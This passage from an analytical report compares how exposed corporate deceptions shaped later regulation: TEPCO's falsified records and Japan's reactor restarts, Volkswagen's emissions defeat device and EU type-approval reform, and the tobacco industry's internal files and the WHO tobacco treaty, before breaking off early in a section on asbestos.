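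Falsified records were at most part of the background to these findings. They showed that TEPCO put its schedule before its duties to the regulator, but the incomplete earthquake checks, which TEPCO had not hidden, showed the same thing. Secrecy did affect the inquiry in another way, because NISA did not answer several requests and the inquiry had to use its legal powers to obtain evidence of collusion from it. According to Eco-Business, the scandals of 2002 and 2007 also made many people suspicious of TEPCO's confused statements about the reactors during the disaster.

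In September 2012, the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The new regulator was outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, as reformers had demanded ten years earlier. Exposing the cover-up had not been enough to bring about this change, which came only after the meltdowns and would probably have followed them even if TEPCO had always kept honest records. Rules that took effect in July 2013 required protection against severe accidents at both existing and new reactors. In its *Conclusion* (2026), an independent inquiry ten years after the disaster still criticised a "homework style" of regulation, in which companies treat meeting the requirements as proof that they are safe. That was also a weakness of the 2003 reforms.

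It is harder to tell how much TEPCO's deceit contributed to public resistance to restarting reactors. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reported that only 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster had restarted by June 2026. Most of the 54 belonged to other companies, so the shutdown was chiefly a response to the meltdowns and the stricter rules that followed. TEPCO did not restart a reactor until 2026, later than some competitors, such as Kyushu Electric, which restarted one under the new rules in 2015. TEPCO's history of lying probably made local approval harder to win, as the trust asymmetry would suggest, but the company had also caused the disaster. From 2021 to 2023, the new regulator barred it from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures there.

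### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2026

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the Sea of Japan coast, is the world's largest nuclear power station and was one of the three plants in the 2002 scandal. TEPCO restarted its reactor 6 in January 2026 but had to stop it within hours, according to PINA's *Nuclear reactor owned by Fukushima plant operator TEPCO to shut down again* (2026). The reactor began commercial operation on 16 April, during a global oil crisis that made its electricity more valuable. When Niigata prefecture accepted the restart, it had asked the national government about matters including evacuation. By November, workers had not finished improvements at any of 88 places on the evacuation routes, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026).

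Reactor 7 has been shut since August 2011. The 2013 rules require each reactor to have a backup facility that can protect its containment after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate aircraft crash. TEPCO missed the October 2025 deadline for reactor 7's facility and cannot run the reactor until the facility is ready. It had hoped to finish in August 2029, but Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reported a further delay of more than a year.

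The regulator has been more flexible about reactor 6. In September 2026 it changed the starting point for the five-year deadline, which moved the reactor's deadline from September 2029 to April 2031. TEPCO's provisional completion date was still five months after the new deadline. On 26 November 2026, the company announced that it would revise the schedules for both reactors, partly because it had found uneven concrete in a main structure. TEPCO disclosed the defect itself, but did not say which reactor's facility was affected or how long repairs would take.

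## Volkswagen, 2015: the emissions deceit and Europe's vehicle testing law

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that kept pollution low during official tests and let it rise on the road. US regulators made the deceit public on 18 September 2015. The United States then punished the company severely under existing laws. European governments punished it lightly at first, but the European Union (EU) passed a new vehicle testing law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had been preparing that law for years. It revised its plan after the scandal and listed the additions separately, which makes this an even better before-and-after comparison than the SARS drafts.

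### How the software worked

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which include a gas that harms health. Exhaust systems can remove much of the NOx, but often in ways that inconvenience the driver. Some of Volkswagen's larger cars, for example, would have needed a bigger tank of cleaning fluid, leaving less luggage space. A defeat device is any part or software that weakens the emission controls in ordinary driving without a legally accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage.

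According to Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, supervisors realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would meet strict new US limits on NOx and still attract enough buyers. Their engineers turned to software that could detect an official emissions test, an idea borrowed from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. Software can recognise these tests because the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists the clues Volkswagen's software used, including the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. When the software detected no test, it cut back the emissions controls, and emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit.

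In November 2006 a supervisor heard some engineers' objections to the software, approved it anyway and told the meeting, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. Two supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to explain this. The engineers then made the software better at recognising tests, and Volkswagen installed the update in cars already on the road, telling customers and regulators that it would improve the vehicles.

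Volkswagen's software both caused the pollution and concealed it, whereas TEPCO hid cracks that already existed. Volkswagen could not have sold the cars if it had first told regulators about the software, so prompt disclosure would have prevented most of the harm. That makes the usual baseline hard to apply. Europe had plenty of excess pollution that people knew about without knowing that anybody had cheated, and this is a more useful comparison.

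### Road tests and false explanations

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported on two Volkswagens and a BMW that carried portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen exceeded the US limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The award for the project was only about $69,000, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) later told a conference.

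The road tests revealed a gap but not its cause, which could have been a design fault. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and set up a task force to answer regulators' questions. In April the task force showed a supervisor what the company might have to pay if regulators discovered the device. Supervisors decided to keep hiding the device while appearing to cooperate. The California Air Resources Board, working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked increasingly specific questions and ran more tests. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees blamed the gap on driving patterns and technical problems.

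Regulators finally got an answer by threatening not to approve the 2016 models. Before a meeting in California on 19 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for continuing the cover-up. One employee ignored it and told the regulators that some cars treated their emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA published its notice on 18 September. Meanwhile, employees in Germany destroyed documents. In November the company denied that its larger diesel engines contained forbidden software, but Audi admitted 17 days later that they did.

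### Punishment in the United States

Volkswagen agreed to take most of its American diesel cars off the market or modify them. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), it also agreed to pay $2.925 billion into a fund for reducing NOx, invest $2 billion in electric vehicle charging and promotion, and pay a civil penalty of $1.45 billion. The criminal fine was another $2.8 billion, and the US Department of Justice required three years' probation and an independent monitor. By March 2017, estimates put the total cost of the scandal to Volkswagen at about $21 billion.

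The company's three felony convictions were all for some form of deception. The US Department of Justice had charged it with conspiring to defraud the government and customers and to violate the Clean Air Act, destroying documents, and making false statements to import the cars. The criminal fine was therefore mostly a punishment for deceit. It was also much larger than one estimate of the harm to health. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that the excess pollution from the cars sold in the United States would cause 59 premature deaths, at a social cost of $450 million. A company that discovered and reported an accidental design fault with the same effects would probably have faced a recall and a much smaller penalty.

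American rules hardly changed. Defeat devices were already illegal, and the NOx limits that Volkswagen evaded came from standards set in 1998. The main change, described in EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, was the agency's announcement a week after its notice that it would include screening for defeat devices in its checks. This addressed a weakness, because the agency's own tests of a few dozen vehicles a year had missed the software. But the screening did not need a new law, and the existing one gave regulators strong powers once they knew the facts.

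### Weak penalties in Europe

In the EU, a manufacturer takes a new model to a national authority for "type approval," which is then valid in every member state. Private firms do much of the testing. Manufacturers paid these firms directly and could choose which national authority to apply to. Between 2004 and 2009, Luxembourg, which has no significant car production, issued 19% of all approvals.

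About 8.5 million of the affected cars were in the EU. Germany ordered a recall, but some governments reacted slowly or did nothing, and only the country that had approved a car could decide how to fix it. The European Court of Auditors found that, by February 2019, no member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules. Prosecutors and consumer authorities used other laws instead. Volkswagen paid €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony, and Audi paid €800 million to Bavaria. Italy's antitrust authority fined the group €5 million, and the Dutch consumer authority imposed its legal maximum of €450,000.

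The two German payments come to about €210 per European car, even if none of the money is attributed to cars sold elsewhere. The US civil and criminal penalties came to about $7,300 per car. The Commission also opened legal proceedings against eight governments. It accused three of having no system of penalties, four of failing to penalise Volkswagen, and Italy of neglecting concerns about Fiat Chrysler's emissions.

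Prosecutions of individuals took longer. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017, but a Munich court did not sentence Audi's former head, Rupert Stadler, until 2023, when it gave him a suspended sentence. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison. Martin Winterkorn, the group's chief executive until September 2015, went on trial in September 2024, but the court soon suspended the case because of his health. Car owners also won compensation, including settlements of about €830 million in Germany in 2020 and £193 million in Britain in 2022. In October 2025 a trial opened in London over similar accusations against five other manufacturers, which deny cheating.

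### The Commission's plan before and after the scandal

The Commission had started reviewing type approval in 2010. In Nwaogu, Vernon and colleagues (2012), *Ex-Post Evaluation and Impact Assessment Study*, consultants examined five problems that the Commission had identified:

- Authorities could not always trace faulty products to a responsible company.
- The duties of different national authorities were unclear.
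- Testing firms varied in quality.
- Recall procedures were confusing.
- Checks that factories built cars to the approved design were weak.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2016) kept these five problems. It was largely prepared before the scandal, and an internal board had reviewed a draft in March 2014. It focused mainly on imports and parts sold for repairs. It argued that the existing system relied on mutual confidence and might have been good enough when most large manufacturers were European. In the European Commission's *Opinion* (2014), the internal board had asked about poor enforcement by some member states. The assessment said in response that there was no evidence of this. Yet about half of the testing firms and authorities that answered a survey had said that companies weakened the system by shopping around for lenient authorities.

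The European Commission's *Additional analysis to complement the impact assessment* (2016) reconsidered the plan after the exposure. It accepted that the concern about imports needed revising, because the worst known offender was European. It also added a sixth problem, the lack of EU supervision of national authorities. The table compares the two plans with the law that followed, Regulation 2018/858.

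| Issue | Planned before the scandal | Added in January 2016 | Law adopted in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing cars already on sale | General rules for national checks | Tests by the Commission as well | Both national authorities and the Commission must test cars |
| Recalls | Commission decides when governments disagree | Any government or the Commission may order a recall | Commission may start recalls and withdraw approvals |
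| EU fines | None | Commission may impose them | Up to €30,000 per vehicle, if no government has already fined the company |
| Supervising testing firms | Stricter rules on independence | Joint audits with the Commission, and no direct payment by manufacturers | Other countries' authorities may review how the firms are supervised, and the Commission may join them |

The European Commission identified its own tests, clearer recalls and stronger penalties as the additions most directly linked to Volkswagen. Tests after sale and large fines make more sense if manufacturers may cheat on purpose than if they can be expected to report their own faults. Nwaogu and colleagues had thought that new legislation on recalls would probably cost more than it was worth, and most companies in the industry had wanted no action on them. But in 2016 the Commission called stronger recall powers and penalties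 essential.

Some of the other additions had less to do with deceit. Coordinating 28 national authorities would have been difficult after any fault in 8.5 million cars, even one that Volkswagen had reported itself. The Commission's plan had also begun to change in 2013, before the scandal, when a dispute over car air conditioning raised doubts about recalls and extended approvals. The Commission also had an institutional interest in taking powers from national governments, so its view of what the scandal required was not neutral.

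The Commission's figures don't show how much the additions were worth. The estimated annual benefit rose from €656 million to about €1 billion, largely because the Commission assumed that the stronger measures would remove 75% of non-compliant products instead of 50%. It also put the environmental harm in Europe at €30 billion or more by multiplying the number of cars by the maximum US penalty for a defeat device, though a penalty is a poor measure of that harm.

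The exposure also sped up the law. The Commission had first announced the reform in its 2011 work programme, but still had not proposed a law when the EPA published its notice. According to the European Parliament, the Commission promised stronger supervision within a week of the scandal. Parliament demanded the same in a resolution on 27 October 2015, and the Commission published its proposal three months later.

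However, politicians kept the national system. The French parliament wanted the Commission to study a European type-approval agency. The Commission rejected the idea because an agency would take years to set up and cost at least four times as much as the Commission's supervision. The final law was weaker in places than the 2016 plan. Under that plan, the Commission and at least three governments would have audited testing firms together. Under the final law, the Commission can choose whether to take part, and these audits are not required where a national accreditation body supervises the firms.

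### Road tests with looser limits

Europe's best-known reform, testing cars on the road, was also under way before the scandal. The Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. In October 2012, a working group set up the year before chose portable equipment for a new test. ICCT (2014) published results from 15 diesel cars in the United States and Europe, covering 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. Members of the working group had supplied nearly all the European data.

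European officials knew about the excess pollution for four years before they knew that Volkswagen had cheated. During those years they did slow technical work on a better test. That is probably the best guide to how they would have continued without the exposure. After the exposure, several governments retested diesel cars and found that almost all recent models exceeded the NOx limits on the road, some by more than ten times. The European Court of Auditors concluded that the scandal had accelerated many of the changes to emissions checks.

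Faster rulemaking did not bring stricter limits. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The Commission first proposed allowing 128 in road tests, but on 28 October 2015, the day after Parliament's resolution, national governments' experts agreed on 168. That limit applied until the end of 2020, when 114.4 replaced it. Some margin was justified because road tests use portable equipment, which is less accurate than a laboratory, but the US limit was 40. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the looser limits in court and won in 2018, but lost on appeal in 2022.

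Even the loose limit made new cars much cleaner. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met it. Models built to the two previous standards had averaged about 800 and 450 milligrams on the road. The improvement came mainly from better exhaust treatment, which manufacturers could have installed sooner.

Old cars improved much less. Volkswagen had recalled more than 8 million cars in the EU, and most manufacturers' recalls involved only new software. Automobile clubs tested nine recalled cars, a very small sample, and found that their motorway emissions had fallen by 25% on average, to 590 milligrams. In the United States, by contrast, Volkswagen had to bring its cars within the limit or scrap them.

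The problem also went far beyond Volkswagen. A later ICCT review of diesel cars built before road testing was introduced found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the group. ICCT chose the threshold for "suspicious", and a high reading does not prove that a car contained an illegal device. But the results suggest that prosecuting one company would not have stopped most of the pollution. In Europe, at least, exposing Volkswagen's deceit drew attention to the whole industry.

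### Fines, inspections and Euro 7

The 2018 law took full effect only in September 2020, too late to punish Volkswagen for the original deceit. It caps fines at €30,000 per vehicle, which is enough to ruin any manufacturer. At that rate, a fine for 8.5 million cars would come to €255 billion. It is unclear whether anyone will impose such a fine, because the law gives little guidance on the size of fines and, as the auditors pointed out, type-approval authorities had never fined a car manufacturer. The Commission's best-known fine over diesel emissions came under competition law. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

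Inspections may also be rare. National authorities must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, and only a fifth of those need an emissions test, which could mean three cars a year in the Netherlands. The Commission's plan to test 40 to 50 models a year would help more. Independent groups may run their own tests, but portable equipment costs around €80,000. Manufacturers could also design cars to do well only under the conditions of the road test, which leaves out aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C.

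The Commission next tried to tighten the limits in November 2022, seven years after the scandal, when it proposed Euro 7. Manufacturers argued that it would divert money from electric cars, and eight governments, including those of France and Italy, opposed new exhaust limits. The version adopted in 2024 kept the existing exhaust limits for cars but added rules on particles from brakes and tyres and on how long batteries must last.

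## Tobacco: the industry's secret documents and the 2003 treaty

In the 1990s, leaks and lawsuits in the United States made public millions of pages of tobacco companies' internal files. Researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. But the companies had hidden how far they privately accepted the link and what they did to stop governments from acting on it. In May 2003, WHO's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a week before they approved WHO's new powers over outbreaks. They would probably have agreed on a tobacco treaty without the files, but it would probably have included weaker protection against the industry.

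### How the files became public

In April 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A few weeks later, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a parcel containing about 4,000 pages of internal papers belonging to one of those companies, Brown & Williamson. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that was sorting the company's papers, had secretly copied them. They included a 1963 memo in which the company's chief lawyer described its business as selling "an addictive drug." Brown & Williamson went to court to get the papers back but lost, and the university put them online in 1995.

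Most of the files came out through lawsuits. Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield sued the main companies in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. As part of the settlement in May 1998, the state's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, required the companies to release millions of pages. The pages went to public depositories in Minnesota and in Guildford, England, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*. Six months later, the companies settled with 46 other states in the Master Settlement Agreement and promised to put their documents online and keep adding to them until 2010. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* puts the total at more than 47 million pages.

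The record is still incomplete. Companies had destroyed some documents and have withheld others as confidential legal advice or trade secrets. Because Japan Tobacco was not part of the Master Settlement Agreement, much less is known about it than about Philip Morris or British American Tobacco (BAT).

Saloojee and Dagli summarised what the files showed in *Tobacco industry tactics for resisting public policy on health*. In December 1953, the heads of nearly all the American cigarette makers met a public relations firm to discuss how to calm the public. They then set up a research council that spent millions of dollars publicising research meant to show that smoking did not cause cancer. Three British scientists visited the American industry in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused cancer. In 1969, an industry document described the strategy with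 the words "Doubt is our product", and Brown & Williamson had advertising copy that compared the cancer warnings to the belief that toads cause warts.

### Large payments and little American law

In the Master Settlement Agreement, the companies agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards and close their main lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute. Before the 1990s, they had fought off smokers' lawsuits for four decades without paying damages. The files made their usual defence, that smokers knew the risk and accepted it, look dishonest. But the states also had a better legal argument than the smokers, because they sued over their own medical costs and the companies could not claim that a state had accepted the risk of smoking.

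The manufacturers would have been in a stronger position if they had said publicly in 1958 what their scientists believed. They would have lost sales and faced warning labels sooner, but later plaintiffs could not have accused them of fraud. Exposure therefore probably made the punishment harsher, although the punishment fell on the companies and not on the people who ran them. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades, but federal prosecutors never charged the seven executives over their testimony.

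New legislation was harder to get. In June 1998, a month after the Minnesota settlement, the Senate blocked a bill by Senator John McCain to regulate tobacco nationally. Saloojee and Dagli cite reports that the industry spent more than $43 million lobbying against it in the first half of that year. The exposure had ruined the companies' credibility on cancer, but they could still win an argument about taxes, and their advertisements moved the debate from health to taxes and big government. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco until 2009.

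### WHO's inquiry into its own enemies

In the summer of 1999, WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, learned from an internal report that the released files contained evidence of efforts to cut funding for tobacco control at the United Nations. She appointed four outside experts to investigate, including David Kessler, who had tried to regulate cigarettes when he headed the Food and Drug Administration. The committee searched the files of the big American companies, BAT and two industry bodies, and interviewed a few people to clarify what it found.

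Its report, WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), came out in August 2000. The companies had regarded WHO as one of their main enemies, and one company's master plan was to "contain, neutralize, [and] reorient" its work on tobacco. The committee found that they had:

- paid consultants who were working for WHO at the same time;
- set up the International Tobacco Growers' Association as a front for their own "third world lobby activities" at WHO;
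- tried to turn other UN agencies, especially the Food and Agriculture Organization, against WHO's policies;
- staged media events to distract from an international conference on smoking;
- spread a distorted account of a 1998 study of passive smoking by WHO's cancer agency.

One case study follows a toxicologist with hidden industry ties who took part in a 1993 UN meeting on the safety of certain fungicides.

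The committee found that some of the schemes had influenced WHO and some had failed, while the effect of others was unclear from the files. It thought it "reasonable to believe" that the campaign had caused significant harm, but it could not count the victims. The inquiry was not neutral, because Brundtland was campaigning for a tobacco treaty and had chosen the investigators herself. But its evidence was the companies' own memos, and some of its findings embarrassed WHO, which had employed people without asking who else was paying them.

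The committee made 58 recommendations. According to WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001), the organisation soon began requiring experts and consultants to declare their interests before it appointed them. The committee also wanted WHO to run a publicity campaign for the planned treaty and the World Health Assembly to discuss whether any of its delegates had ties to tobacco companies.

### What the treaty requires

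The convention covers both the demand for tobacco and its supply, and a country that joins cannot opt out of individual parts. Governments must use taxes and prices to reduce smoking, protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces and public transport, and make manufacturers disclose what is in their products. Health warnings must cover at least 30% of the main sides of a pack, and companies may not use misleading descriptions. Within five years of joining, a country must ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, unless its constitution prevents this. Other articles deal with smuggling, sales to children, help for people who want to quit and alternative work for tobacco farmers.

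Many of these duties leave governments a lot of freedom, and the treaty has no penalties for governments that ignore them. Most of the duties also have nothing to do with concealment. Taxes and warnings would be sensible responses to a product that kills its users even if the manufacturers had been honest.

Two passages do respond to the industry's conduct. In the preamble, governments recognise the need to watch for industry attempts to "undermine or subvert" tobacco control. Article 5.3 requires them, "in accordance with national law", to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Governments must also promote public access to information about the industry, and they agree to work towards a global system for monitoring its activities.

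### From the files to the text

Governments drafted the first provisional texts in October 1999 and March 2000, before the inquiry reported. The negotiating chair produced a new draft in mid-2002, and negotiators agreed on the final text on 1 March 2003.

| Subject | Provisional texts, 2000 | Chair's draft, 2002 | Final text, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups praised for helping tobacco control | Include private industry | Private industry removed | Only groups not affiliated with the tobacco industry |
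| Warning about subversion in the preamble | None | None | Governments need to be alert to it |
| Protecting policy from the industry | Not among the general duties | Avoid "undue interference" | Protect policy from the industry's vested interests |
| Liability for harm | Industry accountable for past, present and future harm | Industry responsible, but each country decides how far | Left to each country, without naming the industry |

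The warning in the preamble has the clearest origin. On 22 May 2001, in the World Health Assembly's *Transparency in tobacco control process* (2001), governments noted the inquiry's findings "with great concern." They urged WHO and each other "to be alert to any efforts by the tobacco industry" to continue subverting policy, and asked WHO to keep them informed of industry activities with a "negative impact on tobacco control efforts." The preamble repeats the last two phrases almost word for word. Readers can trace the passage from the companies' memos through the inquiry and the resolution to the treaty.

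The evidence for Article 5.3 is weaker. The chair's draft of mid-2002, written a year after the resolution, contained an early version of the article but did not borrow the resolution's wording. The guidelines that governments adopted for the article in 2008 open by citing the inquiry, the resolution and the preamble together, as WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* (2017) shows. But that was five years after the treaty, when it was easy to oversimplify the article's origins in hindsight. No public transcript of the negotiations exists to show who proposed it or why. Delegates were also meeting tobacco lobbyists during the talks, and may have wanted protection from the lobbying they saw themselves.

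The files had less effect on how the treaty dealt with liability. Saloojee and Dagli wanted it to make every company disclose what it had known about the dangers of smoking, when it learned this and what it did in response. The final text does not require this disclosure. At the drafting meetings, several delegations had already objected to holding the industry accountable in the treaty and wanted to leave the matter to national law. Governments were more willing to guard against future interference by the industry than to create an international duty to pay for past harm.

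### Whether the treaty needed the scandal

The idea of a treaty predated the leaks. Two American legal scholars, Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor, had promoted it since 1993. The World Health Assembly asked for a feasibility study in 1995 and called for a treaty in 1996. The Brown & Williamson papers were already public, but most of the industry's files were not, and nobody had yet documented the campaign against WHO.

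The best evidence that a treaty was coming anyway is from the industry. In 1997, Philip Morris paid a consultancy to study the proposal. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, the consultants thought stopping the treaty was unrealistic and advised the company to influence the wording instead. They had a commercial interest in selling the company a long campaign, but they made this judgement privately, before the Minnesota settlement, and they wanted the treaty to fail.

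It is harder to say whether the files made the treaty come sooner. Governments took no major formal step between the 1996 resolution and May 1999, when they set up the bodies to draft and negotiate the text. By then the files had become public, and Brundtland had taken office in July 1998 with tobacco as one of her priorities, so either could explain the timing. The negotiators met their target of May 2003, but governments had set that target after the files were released, so meeting it does not show how fast the negotiators would have worked without the files.

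WHO had its own reasons to act. *Balancing science and political economy* traces WHO's work on tobacco to a 1970 resolution. By 1999 the World Bank was arguing that few countries would lose jobs if people smoked less, which weakened the industry's favourite argument with finance ministers. Canada backed the treaty strongly, while Brazil and Thailand wanted to extend abroad what they had achieved at home. *State Support* gives governments much of the credit even for the campaign groups, because governments funded WHO to help build an alliance of those groups. Laurent Huber, who joined the American group Action on Smoking and Health in 2000, recalls in *WHO FCTC* (Huber and Arendt-Manning, 2025) that his instructions were to do everything he could for the treaty.

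These groups used the files, and the exposure made it easier to limit the industry's role. WHO admitted one of the campaign groups, Infact, into official relations in April 2001, weeks before the Assembly passed its resolution. Tobacco companies could testify at a public hearing in October 2000, but they had no seat at the negotiations. Without the files, some governments might have treated the companies as ordinary businesses with a right to be consulted, much as the first provisional texts had included private industry among the groups that would help with tobacco control.

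Scientists had disclosed the danger of smoking, but the companies denied it for forty years, and their denials are part of the reason governments did so little before 1994. The slow response in those years is therefore not evidence of how governments would have responded if the companies had been honest. If the companies had admitted the danger in the 1950s, countries might have introduced warnings and advertising bans decades before the treaty, and many people who died of smoking might have quit. Exposure brought large payments and Article 5.3, but only after the deceit had worked for decades.

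### The campaign against the treaty

The companies kept lobbying in secret while researchers were reading their older internal documents. Grüning, Weishaar and colleagues reconstructed one campaign in *Tobacco industry attempts to influence and use the German government*, drawing on later releases of the same archive. They retrieved more than 3,000 documents and used 74 in their analysis.

Germany looked promising to the companies because its delegates had reportedly called the treaty an unnecessary distraction in 1996. In March 1999, ten months after the Minnesota settlement, a former spokesman for the German cigarette manufacturers' association posed as a journalist to interview a health ministry official about the country's position. The association then lobbied the finance and economics ministries, which it hoped would restrain the health ministry. The health ministry had planned to consult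 other departments after the first drafting meeting in October 1999, but the association helped get the discussion moved to before the meeting. The ministries decided that Germany should support only health information, labelling and rules on cigarette contents. According to an industry report, the German delegation "was silent" at the drafting meeting.

BAT and its allies asked governments for a "broad" and "flexible" treaty, meaning one without firm obligations. Germany repeatedly made the same argument. Grüning and his colleagues conclude that Germany served the industry's interests throughout and helped to limit what the European Union could negotiate for. Much of their evidence comes from lobbyists reporting to their employers, who had reason to exaggerate their influence. Germany had also opposed European tobacco laws before, so it might have taken a similar position without much persuasion.

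The other main obstacle was the US government. In January 2003, Judith Wilkenfeld of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American advocacy group, complained that the latest draft reflected the positions of Washington and Philip Morris. Both governments were still holding out at the last negotiating session that February, according to the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. They did not get everything they wanted, however. The 2002 draft had only asked countries to reduce and gradually phase out advertising, but the final text required a full ban wherever a country's constitution allowed one. Grüning and colleagues note that other researchers credit developing countries with much of the treaty's strength.

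Germany ratified the treaty in December 2004. American courts had done more than any others to expose the industry, and the treaty used the results. The United States signed the treaty in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate for approval. In *Call to Action*, Mackey, Liang and colleagues (2014) were still urging US ratification ten years later.

### Article 5.3 in practice

The convention came into force on 27 February 2005 and had 183 parties in March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026). The 2008 guidelines call the conflict between the industry's interests and public health "irreconcilable." They advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when necessary and to do so openly, to refuse partnerships with them, and to keep officials free of conflicts of interest. They also advise countries that own tobacco companies to treat them like any other.

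These passages have had some practical effect. The parties must consider both Article 5.3 and the preamble's warning when an organisation asks to observe their meetings. Bialous (2015) reports in *Article 5.3 and International Tobacco Industry Interference* that they twice turned down Interpol because of its links to the industry, including a partnership with Philip Morris International. But the International Labour Organization remained an observer while working with Japan Tobacco's international arm on child labour in tobacco growing.

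Global Issues' *Public Health Besieged by Industry Interference* (2025) names Botswana, Ethiopia, Finland, the Netherlands and Palau as countries where the tobacco industry has little influence over policy. Many other countries have no register of lobbyists and do not tell the public when officials meet tobacco companies. In Malawi, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zambia, which all grow tobacco, industry pressure has prevented even basic advertising bans.

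The industry also targets the treaty's meetings. Génération Sans Tabac's *Delegations implicated in blocking WHO international negotiations* describes how a few delegations, including those of Jordan, Malawi, Zimbabwe and Guatemala, helped block a proposed panel of independent experts after four days of debate. In October 2025, a month before the parties met again, the treaty's secretariat warned them that the industry was intensifying its efforts to interfere. The campaign group Corporate Accountability urged delegations to declare their interests before the meeting, 24 years after the World Health Assembly had asked governments to find out which of their delegates had ties to the industry.

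## Asbestos, PFAS and GM ignition switches: lawsuits with little new regulation

American companies hid evidence about asbestos, PFAS (a group of industrial chemicals) and a faulty ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars. As with tobacco, much of it came out through lawsuits, and the companies and their insurers paid many billions of dollars. New rules came late or were modest. The United States banned the remaining uses of one type of asbestos 47 years after lawyers obtained the industry's incriminating letters. It limited PFAS in drinking water 23 years after a lawyer sent regulators DuPont's files. After the GM scandal, Congress refused to make it a crime for car companies to hide deadly defects.

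### Asbestos: letters from the 1930s and a ban in 2024

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, so manufacturers put it in insulation, roofing and brakes. Inhaling the fibres can cause lung scarring, called asbestosis, and cancers such as mesothelioma, usually decades later. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The lawyer agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible. Lawyers for sick workers obtained the letters in 1977.

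By then workers could already win in court. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) dates modern asbestos litigation to 1973, when a federal appeals court decided an insulation worker's case, *Borel v. Fibreboard*. The letters undermined the companies' defence that they could not have known of the danger at the time, and they helped workers ask for punitive damages. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, facing more than 16,000 lawsuits. By 2002 about 730,000 people had made claims against asbestos companies, and the companies and their insurers had spent an estimated $70 billion. About 100 companies eventually went bankrupt.

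The first asbestos regulations were not a response to the letters. Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, published a study of deaths among insulation workers in 1964, and the federal government limited asbestos in workplace air in 1972. By 1986 it had cut that limit by 96%, and Congress had ordered schools to inspect their buildings for asbestos. These reforms were substantial, but the published medical research explains them at least as well as the exposure of the letters does.

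In 1989, after ten years of preparation, the EPA banned nearly all asbestos products. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately, and the judges found that it had not properly compared the alternatives. They objected that banning asbestos pipes, shingles and coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years. The EPA did not ban another chemical under the act for more than 25 years.

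Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and many supporters of the change cited the failed asbestos ban. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type still imported. The rule covers brakes, several kinds of gasket and the filters that some chlorine plants use, with deadlines ranging from months to years. In 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the ban, then dropped the plan within weeks.

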